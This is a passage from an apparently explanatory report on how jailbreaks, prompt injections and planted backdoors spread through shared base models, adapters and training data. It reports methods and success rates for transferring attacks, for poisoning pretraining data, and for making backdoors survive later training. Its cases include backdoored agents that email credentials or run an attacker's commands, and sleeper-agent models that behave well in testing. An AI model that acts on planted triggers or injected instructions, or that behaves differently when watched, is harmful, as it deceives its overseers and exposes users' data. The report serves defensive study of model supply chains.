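| Nothing (the base itself) | 84.7–98.8% | 99.7% |
| Language model | 41.2–70.8% | 93.1% |
| Language model and the connector between the two halves | 42.8–65.3% | 92.6% |
| Language model and image encoder | 0% | 89.2% |
| Everything | 0% | 86.5% |

The ordinary attack image never worked after fine-tuning had changed the image encoder, which turns pixels into hidden states. Wang and colleagues think such images fit one model's exact weights too closely. Their improved attack made small random changes to the encoder's weights throughout the search for an image, so the image had to work on many slightly different models. It also added a written instruction about how to begin the reply. The attack succeeded 86.5% of the time after full fine-tuning, and 96.4% of the time on a smaller,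 two-billion-weight model. Without the random changes, the success rate fell from 86.5% to 1.9%.

A firm that fully fine-tuned this model and tested it by replaying attacks that beat the base would have measured a success rate of 0%, and might have concluded that the model had inherited no weakness. The second attack shows that the weakness was still there and that the first attack was just no longer targeting it correctly.

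The 86.5% comes from a fairly loose test, which counted a reply as a success if it opened with the target words and contained no standard refusal phrase. In a separate test that supports the result, Wang and colleagues showed the fully fine-tuned model the image without the written instruction and asked it to continue provocative sentences. The share of toxic continuations rose from 15.1% to 58.2%, as measured by one of two automatic classifiers.

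They also found a weakness that fine-tuning had introduced. After they trained the language half on a general-purpose dataset, with no harmful intent, the model failed to refuse 45.4% of harmful requests even without an attack, compared with 0.4% for the base. The descendants in *One Leak Away* showed no such damage after light training on text. A firm that finds its product easier to jailbreak than expected can't assume that the weakness came from the base model.

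### Ancestry and family

Models from the same developer often share a name without one being a descendant of another. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr measured how well prompt injections transfer between such models. They optimised injections with GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and then replayed them on seven other models. The models ran as agents in simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat systems, where a program checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted.

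The transfer test used only injections that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, in 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same series, injections made for one specific task succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% on Qwen3-4B. Injections made to work across many tasks succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 47.5%. The specific injections therefore kept about 40% of their success rate, and the general ones kept about three quarters. Success rates were below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the general injections succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

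None of this was strictly inheritance. Fine-tuning doesn't change how many weights a model has, so a model with four billion weights and one with 32 billion can't be fine-tuned versions of each other. They share a developer and a generation, and presumably much of their training data and methods. The smaller model may also have been distilled from larger models in the same family, which is common practice. Any of these could give two models similar weaknesses even if they share no weights.

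Part of the 24.7–36.0% may not be due to transfer. Each injection contained the attacker's request in plain words, with optimised text on either side. On Qwen3-4B, a plain request alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the team-chat tasks and 20% in the banking tasks. If Qwen3-32B follows plain requests about as often, some of these injections would have worked on it without any optimisation. Hofer and colleagues would need to report how often the plain requests work on each of the other models to settle this.

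Other results suggest that a model's family name is a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer to it. The GCG prompts made on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna succeeded 40.2% of the time on Llama 2 7B's descendants but only 0.6% on descendants of Llama 2 13B, even though Llama 2 13B came from the same developer in the same release. Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly from Qwen2-VL to the next generation, Qwen2.5-VL. A firm that switches between Qwen3 models may therefore keep some of its exposure to old attacks, while a firm that switches between Llama 2 models may lose most of it.

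Models from different developers may still be vulnerable to the same attacks. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer between companies' models only with optimised gibberish, but the injections that people wrote in the Gray Swan competition often worked on unrelated models.

### What decides how much a product inherits

More fine-tuning should remove more of the base model's weaknesses, but the experiments cover only a narrow range of fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for one descendant of Llama 2 7B, and the guided attack worked about equally well each time. Adapters with about 0.06% as many trainable weights as the full model gave results close to those of full fine-tuning. A further round of reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered the TSR by 5 to 13 percentage points. The attack still succeeded 52–64% of the time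 on models with 70 billion weights, but the researchers fine-tuned models of that size only with adapters.

The retraining in these four papers is far lighter than the extra training that Cursor gave Composer 2, and the papers don't show which attacks survive retraining on that scale. Which weights change may matter as much as how many. In the vision-language experiments, ordinary images remained partly effective when the language model was changed, but had no effect when the encoder was changed as well.

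The type of attack makes a larger difference than most of these training choices. On descendants of Llama 3 8B with the same fine-tuning, the TSR was 12.4% for GCG and 75.8% for the guided attack. Attackers who expect fine-tuning can prepare by developing the attack on descendants they fine-tune themselves, as Tan and colleagues did, or on randomly altered copies. A measured rate of inheritance therefore depends on the attack as much as on the product.

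Filters added by the firm can stop some inherited attacks. One common filter catches gibberish by rejecting text that a language model rates as very improbable, but it stopped none of the guided attack's prompts because they read naturally enough. Adding 1,000 examples of refused requests to the fine-tuning data lowered the TSR from 69.6% to 66.6% for Llama 2 7B and from 89.0% to 75.4% for DeepSeek. A method that retrains the model to disrupt the hidden states behind harmful answers did better, but still left rates of 48–67% across the eight bases. Tan and colleagues' proposed defence, which secretly alters the base before fine-tuning, lowered the rates to 16–34%. They did not test a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, although many products have one.

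The surrounding application is the least studied of these influences. In the three studies of descendants, researchers sent jailbreaks straight to a model. Hofer and colleagues tested injections, but not on descendants. The purchasing assistant would combine the supplier's paragraph with a system prompt and other documents, and would need to call the right tool before any order went out. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed previously successful attacks in commercial harnesses, most failed even though the model was unchanged. An attacker with a copy of the base model can test attacks on it as often as they like, but would still have to guess how the rest of the product works or find a way to query the product.

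## Weaknesses shared by models with different weights

If the purchasing firm doesn't want to share a base model with so many other products, it can switch to another vendor. A model with different weights, and probably different training data, would then process an attacker's text. The attacks described so far give mixed evidence on how much that would help. Those that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition worked 44–81% of the time on other models, whereas Hofer and colleagues' optimised injections often worked on a larger Qwen model but hardly ever on GPT-5.

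### Wrong answers in common

Much of the evidence on how similar different vendors' models are comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 12,032. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guesses among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

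More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a regression on Helm results, two models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Sharing a company or an architecture had a larger effect on the Hugging Face leaderboard, at 6.6 and 7.6 points respectively. A firm that switches from one leading vendor to another is therefore moving between the kind of models whose errors overlap most.

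Models from different vendors can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement connecting the two models. For comparison, the figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is probably built on the other.

The 60% figure doesn't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Suppose each of two models gets 10% of questions wrong. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they will give the same wrong answer on 6%. In both cases, they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

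Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that covers all the questions, including those that only one model gets wrong. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities they assign to each. The baseline, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that get 80% of four-option questions right should agree about 65% of the time by chance ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$). If they agree 80% of the time, CAPA is about 0.42. A CAPA of zero means the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value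 means they agree less often.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. CAPA rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If a firm buys a second model to check the first, the second could overrate the first's answers in the same way if the two are similar.

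Both studies' chance baselines treat every wrong option as equally likely. But exam writers often include a tempting wrong answer, which two unrelated models may both choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, estimating for each question how often other models' wrong answers coincide, so that errors common to most models don't count as evidence that a particular pair is similar.

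### From shared errors to shared exploits

Even a perfect measure of shared errors wouldn't show which exploits models share, because attackers look for inputs that exams don't contain. Two models could make the same mistakes in chemistry but respond differently to the supplier's claim about the compliance department. The Gray Swan competition also showed that accuracy is a poor guide to security, so the tendency of accurate models to make the same errors doesn't establish that attacks transfer between them more easily.

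Errors in code are closer to exploits, because an attacker may be able to use them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which nine models from several vendors made broadly the same coding errors. In another study it cites, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The paper concludes that having different vendors is weak evidence that models fail independently. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs written by 12 models and finds that manual inspection is still the most reliable way to tell whether failures have the same cause.

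The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 small models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. Models pretrained on the same dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then sent each of the resulting 150 models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

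| What two models share | Correlation between their results, prompt by prompt | How well one model's most effective prompts work on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% as well |
| The dataset, but not the run | 0.811 | 93.1% as well |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% as well |

Different weights reduced the overlap in weaknesses, but most of it remained. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 27% of pairs from different runs, compared with 67% of pairs from the same run. An attacker would therefore often have to change methods to get the best results, but wouldn't lose much by reusing the old prompts.

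The 0.779 figure probably overstates how alike two vendors' models are, since all these models had the same architecture, size and safety training. Some of the agreement also arises because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and comply when the strongest templates are used. When Chang and colleagues removed those effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.21 to 0.53. Models that share a base model therefore seem to share specific weaknesses that general similarity doesn't explain.

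That difference was large enough to identify a model's pretraining run. With 50 random prompts, the researchers picked the correct run from all 75 in 98% of trials. A customer might use the same idea to check whether two suppliers have built on the same base model, although the researchers tested it only on models with nearly identical post-training.

### Why some attacks cross between unrelated models

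Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack works on unrelated models depends partly on where it acts. Attacks that change the input, such as the words of an email, can work on unrelated models, they say, but attacks that directly change the numbers inside a model usually can't.

Two networks can be equally vulnerable to harmful inputs but respond differently to the same change in their internal numbers. This has been proved for a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a list of internal numbers $\phi(x)$ and takes a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network has internal numbers related to those of the first by a rotation $Q$, and its weights compensate for the rotation, so both networks give the same output for every input. A harmful change to the input therefore harms both equally. Adding $\delta$ to the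 internal numbers, however, changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which is usually quite different. If the rotation is random and there are $H$ internal numbers, the average size of the effect on the second network is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first. With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

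In one set of experiments, researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the images also worked on classifiers other than the one attacked, but attacks that changed the inner layers mostly didn't. The researchers also tested *soft prompts*, which are lists of numbers that enter a language model in place of words. These jailbroke the model they were made for but very rarely any other.

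Soft prompts transferred among 13 versions of a single Llama model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The hidden states of any two versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For independently developed models, the average was below 0.05. Sharing a base model therefore exposes a product to a kind of attack that rarely transfers between different vendors' models. But an attacker needs access to the model's internals to use a soft prompt, and a hosted product normally accepts only text, files and images.

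Images are a special case because, in many vision-language models, a small connector turns them into numbers that go straight into the language model. Gupta and colleagues therefore think that an image attack behaves like an attack on the model's internals, which would explain why two earlier teams couldn't get image jailbreaks to transfer. This also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that ordinary attack images stopped working once fine-tuning had changed the image encoder. Text attacks transferred better. Gibberish text made on two vision-language models at a time had success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 others, with some sign that it worked better where the language model was the same.

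The supplier's paragraph is an input attack, so differences between the models' internals wouldn't stop it. But the proof assumes that the two networks respond identically to every input, and no two vendors' models do. The proof shows that input attacks can transfer between models, but it can't be used to predict which ones will.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for features that predict whether a suffix transfers. They generated 10,000 gibberish suffixes on each of four open models. For each model, they calculated a *refusal direction*, the difference between its average hidden state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Suffixes transferred best when they pushed the hidden state strongly away from that direction. They also transferred more easily to requests that activated the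 direction only weakly without the suffix. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little.

Gibberish attacks developed on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak than Qwen, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's attacks did to Llama. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had beaten the most resistant model also worked well on other models. An attacker may therefore do best to develop attacks on the most resistant model available, even if none of the intended victims uses it.

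Model similarity also helps predict whether a jailbreak will transfer, according to Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from three families. They measured similarity by checking whether two models' hidden states grouped the same harmless prompts together. The more similar the models, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. Similarity is therefore a warning sign, but a firm can't assume that dissimilar models are safe from each other's jailbreaks.

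### Systemic adversarial robustness

These studies compare models two at a time, but an attacker with many targets wants to know how many different attacks are needed to break most of them. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. *Systemic adversarial robustness* (SAR) is the smallest number of distinct attacks that compromises a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. For $M$ models and a share of $1-\delta$:

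$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M}\,\min\{\,|V| : \text{the attacks in } V \text{ together break at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models}\,\}$$

Suppose there are five models, A to E, and three possible attacks. Attack 1 breaks A, B and C, attack 2 breaks C and D, and attack 3 breaks E. No single attack breaks four models, but attacks 1 and 2 together do, so SAR is 2/5, or 0.4, at 80% coverage. Breaking all five takes all three attacks, so SAR is 0.6 at full coverage. If one attack broke all five, SAR would be 0.2, and if every model needed its own attack, it would be 1. The paper also sets SAR to 1 when no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, so a group with one unbreakable model gets the same score at full coverage as a group of weak models that share no weakness.

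A low SAR can mean that the models are simply weak, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues take it to imply highly correlated weaknesses. Suppose an attacker tries 100 attacks on five models whose failures are independent. If each attack breaks each model 30% of the time, there is about a 22% chance that at least one attack breaks all five. If the rate rises to 40%, the chance rises to about 64%, even though the failures are still independent. SAR, like Bommasani and colleagues' $H$, should therefore be reported with each model's failure rate.

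Finding the smallest number of inputs that would break a chosen share of the models is impractical because there are too many possible inputs to check. The researchers therefore estimate it with a greedy search. A program looks for an input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest until it reaches the chosen share. The number of inputs it finds is an upper bound on the minimum, because those inputs are enough to reach that share but a smaller set might be too.

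For example, if one attack breaks models A, B and C and another breaks D, E and F, two attacks are enough to break all six. If a third attack breaks A, B, D and E, the program will choose it first because it breaks four models. It will then need both of the other attacks to break C and F, and will report that three attacks are needed.

The paper limits how far the greedy method can go wrong. If $k^*$ is the true minimum, $\hat{k}$ the estimate and $\tau$ the number of models to break, then

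$$k^* \le \hat{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*$$

The quantity $\alpha$ measures how well the search performs. If every search finds the input that breaks the most remaining models, $\alpha$ is 1, and the estimate for six models is at most about 2.8 times the minimum. If searches find inputs that break only half as many, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and this limit rises to about 4.6 times. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ in practice, so the researchers use the theorem as a guide rather than a guarantee.

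### Does a shared teacher create shared weaknesses?

The researchers used SAR to study distillation in two groups of open models. They tested each group before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and after further fine-tuning on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. One group had five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. The table gives the mean number of attacks needed per harmful request, over 100 requests.

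| Models to break | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All eight | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The figures from before this shared training matter most to a firm choosing a vendor. At that point, about two attacks per request were enough to break half of a group drawn from five developers. After both rounds of training, SAR at full coverage fell from 0.543 to 0.288 for the six models and from 0.676 to 0.478 for the eight. If each attack cost $50,000 to find, breaking all eight would cost about $191,000, down from $270,000. However, the search used the weights of every model in the group, which an attacker wouldn't have for closed models.

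It's less clear that sharing a teacher caused the decline, because fine-tuning can weaken each model separately, whatever the source of the data, as it did with Wang and colleagues' vision-language model. The paper doesn't include the comparison needed to separate the two explanations, which would train copies of the same models on the same number of answers from different teachers, or on unrelated text. It also counts a model as compromised without any attack if the model answers the plain harmful request, so a general loss of refusals could lower the number of attacks needed.

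For the six-model group, there may be another explanation. The appendix describes what seems to be the same group as base models with no safety training, in which case they had little safety to lose. Models like that can respond to a request by rambling, and the judge counted only harmful responses. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers may have made them better at answering requests of every kind. The two teachers' effects are hard to reconcile as well, since DeepSeek-R1 did most of the damage to the larger group and Opus to the smaller one. (The paper is inconsistent about some details. Its main text names Opus 4.6 as the teacher, for example, while parts of the appendix name Opus 4.5.)

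Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have some evidence that SAR fell by more than individual weakness would explain. In a group of ten small language models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0% and the models' average individual robustness by only 5.3%. But, as the 100-attack example shows, a small change in individual robustness can have a large effect on a group even when failures are independent.

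A simpler experiment with handwritten digits is more persuasive. The researchers trained 20 varied image classifiers on 240,000 images labelled by one teacher. SAR fell, although each classifier was about as robust as before. However, all 20 had trained on the same images, and Bommasani and colleagues found that shared data can itself make models fail on the same cases.

Angell and colleagues came closer to testing the teacher's influence on language models. They trained each student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it wouldn't lose its safety training. Teacher and student came from different families; for example, Llama 3.1 taught Qwen 2.5. After training, the student's hidden states were more similar to the teacher's, and jailbreaks made on the student worked better on the teacher. The teacher's weights hadn't changed,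 so a loss of its own safety training can't explain why it became easier to attack.

The experiment shows that even harmless answers can carry enough information to make attacks transfer better. This weakens the protection a closed model gets from keeping its weights secret, since an attacker could collect its harmless answers and use them to train an open model to practise attacks on. The experiment doesn't establish the SAR paper's claim that two students of one teacher become vulnerable to the same attacks.

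## Compromises planted before a base model is released

The attacks described so far exploit accidental weaknesses, but an attacker could also plant a weakness in a base model before anyone builds on it. Suppose a backdoor makes a model approve any offer that cites a certain trade standard. The purchasing, contract and email assistants would all inherit it, and each would probably pass its owner's tests, because no test offer cites that standard.

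There appears to be no confirmed public case of a planted backdoor in a widely used base model. The evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, mostly in small models.

### Where a compromise can enter

| Entry point | Who could plant something | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Web training data | Anyone who can post on a page that a crawler copies | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the data |
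| Post-training data | The developer's staff, and contractors who supply examples | Usually only the developer |
| Published weights | The developer, or anyone who uploads an altered copy | Anyone, but the numbers don't reveal what the model will do |
| Adapters | Whoever trains or publishes the adapter | Anyone who downloads it, with the same limit |
| Conversion to another file format | Whoever converts the file | Anyone who can run both versions and compare them |

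Planting harmful material in training data is called *data poisoning*. The web is the most open route, but much of what people post there never reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments under web pages. In a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, 3.4% of pages had comments. When the researchers inserted their own text in place of those comments, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of one published data pipeline. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a random page:

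$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

Graf and colleagues simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites, many of which may block automated posts. In the simulation, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. Text in online advertisements never reached the training data because it was not part of the text extracted from each page. Developers who publish their data and filters let outsiders look for poison, but also let attackers check in advance whether their poison will get past the filters.

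Post-training data is usually private, so an attacker would need to tamper with it through a contractor or a crowdsourced dataset, but might not need to change much of it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples. Its trigger was the length of the input, so a content filter had nothing suspicious to find. In one demonstration, once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to someone else in 75% of trials.

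Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result. The security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned one in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. After ten poisoned examples, her model reliably wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) mentions a small demonstration in which a backdoored adapter made an agent send data out by email. A firm that tests a base model and then adds someone else's adapter therefore needs to test the combination.

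Conversion often rounds a model's weights so that it fits on a smaller machine, so the converted model isn't exactly the one its developer tested. Tiny numerical differences can hide a backdoor. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, demonstrated a model that behaved normally on an Nvidia chip but ran a command on an Apple computer. The weights were identical, and only the chips' rounding differed. CertiK built the model to show this, so it isn't evidence that ordinary conversion activates backdoors, but it does mean that a firm should test a model on the hardware and in the format it will use.

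### Malicious code in model files

An attacker can put malware in a model file or its metadata that runs as soon as someone loads the model, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns. This is a *code compromise*, because the harmful part is ordinary software. In a *model compromise*, the file may contain only numbers, and the harm comes from the behaviour they produce.

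Ordinary supply-chain security handles code compromise reasonably well. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list defences such as signed files, isolated loaders, scans of the libraries a program depends on, and inventories of its components. These defences need steady work. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities in 75 software projects used to build or run language models. Fixes were available for 300 of them, and 8% of those fixes didn't work.

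A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, which stops a third party from passing off an altered copy as the original. However, a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it will pass the check. Compromised software can also lead to compromised weights, and vice versa: malicious code in a training system could alter the weights, and a backdoored agent could download malware.

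### The 2025 poisoning study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The training data grew in proportion to the model, reaching 260 billion tokens for the largest. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the team trained each combination three times.

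Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured success by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

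The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's data would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why they don't need more poisoned examples than smaller models do. But the amount of clean data also mattered little when model size was fixed. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success. Clean examples probably do little to weaken a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, so they give the model no reason to unlearn its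 response to it.

The study's main experiment tested a narrow and fairly harmless behaviour. The researchers also made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive post-training. The random text might not survive a developer's data preparation. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes the random text but keeps about two-thirds of planted claims written as ordinary prose. The comments in their study averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so the estimate of 190,000 pages combines two different kinds of poison.

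### Backdoors that make agents run commands

The most important extension so far is a backdoor meant to make an agent take a harmful action, namely downloading and running a program from the attacker's website. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands.

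Researchers tested two kinds of poisoned training documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw a trigger and gave a harmful command. Others were ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change, that mentioned the command as the normal thing to do when the trigger appeared. The prose worked much better and is also harder to filter out. The researchers suggest that it teaches the model the link between trigger and command as a fact, which later training on clean conversations doesn't correct.

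The trigger was either a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or a file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. For the prose poison after all post-training, the table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
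|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A backdoor that worked on 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% on this test, so the backdoor is less reliable than the 92.7% figure suggests. A low success rate might still be enough for an attacker, since a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests of ability.

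The attack also took about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 2025 study. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run that used the weaker trigger. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiments. So 250 documents may be enough for a simple backdoor measured before post-training, but nobody has shown that so few can plant a dangerous action that lasts.

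The absolute number of poisoned examples also seems to matter when fine-tuning agents. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent to send out credentials whenever the system date was in 2026, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When these outnumbered the clean ones, the agent also misbehaved on other dates, which would make such a backdoor easier to notice.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

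Hubinger and colleagues made this question prominent in 2024 with their paper *Sleeper Agents*. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts, they trained models to behave well in testing but harmfully when the context suggested real use, for example when the prompt gave a certain year. Some of these backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models. But the researchers installed them after pretraining, so the experiment didn't show whether poisoned web data could have the same effect.

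Later results are more complicated. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) considers a firm that downloads a backdoored model and turns it into a programming agent. The backdoor made the model send a credentials file to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in code. At first, it worked every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean examples, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving programming tasks.

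They also tested a reinforced backdoor, which they had trained further to make it last. Suppose $L_b$ measures how badly the backdoor works, so that a low value is good for the attacker. One small step of clean fine-tuning changes it roughly as follows:

$$L_b(\text{after}) \approx L_b(\text{before}) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_b$ and $g_c$ are the gradients (directions of steepest increase) of the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, clean training weakens the backdoor. An attacker can therefore help a backdoor survive by making it stronger initially, or by shaping it so that the gradients are less opposed.

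| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor: after fine-tuning, then after reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor: after fine-tuning, then after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8%, 7% | 21%, 22% |
| 7 billion | 20%, 20% | 74%, 76% |
| 30 billion | 7%, 8% | 37%, 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. One likely reason is that the trigger never came up during reinforcement learning, so the model lost no reward for the harmful response. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so differences of one or two points are meaningless.

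The results for the largest model are less alarming than they look, because adding the backdoor cut the share of tasks the model solved in a standard programming benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%. A firm that ran the benchmark would have seen that something was wrong, even if it didn't suspect a backdoor.

According to press coverage, the length-triggered backdoor also still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A firm can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, although fine-tuning may well weaken one that wasn't designed to survive it.

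Researchers disagree about whether larger models retain poisoned behaviour better. Hu and colleagues found that they do, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while the two largest kept less than 15%. These models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights, but the type of behaviour may matter more than size. A brand preference has no trigger, so general training in how to answer questions can change it directly, whereas a backdoor is not activated during clean training.

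### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from another model through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning* in 2025, and found it mainly when the two models started from the same base. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment with open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love wolves and had it write 10,000 sequences of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number or a separator, they trained a student model on the sequences and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

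The student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers at the most effective adapter size, compared with 8.9% for a model without that training. No filter that looks for text about wolves could have prevented this increase.

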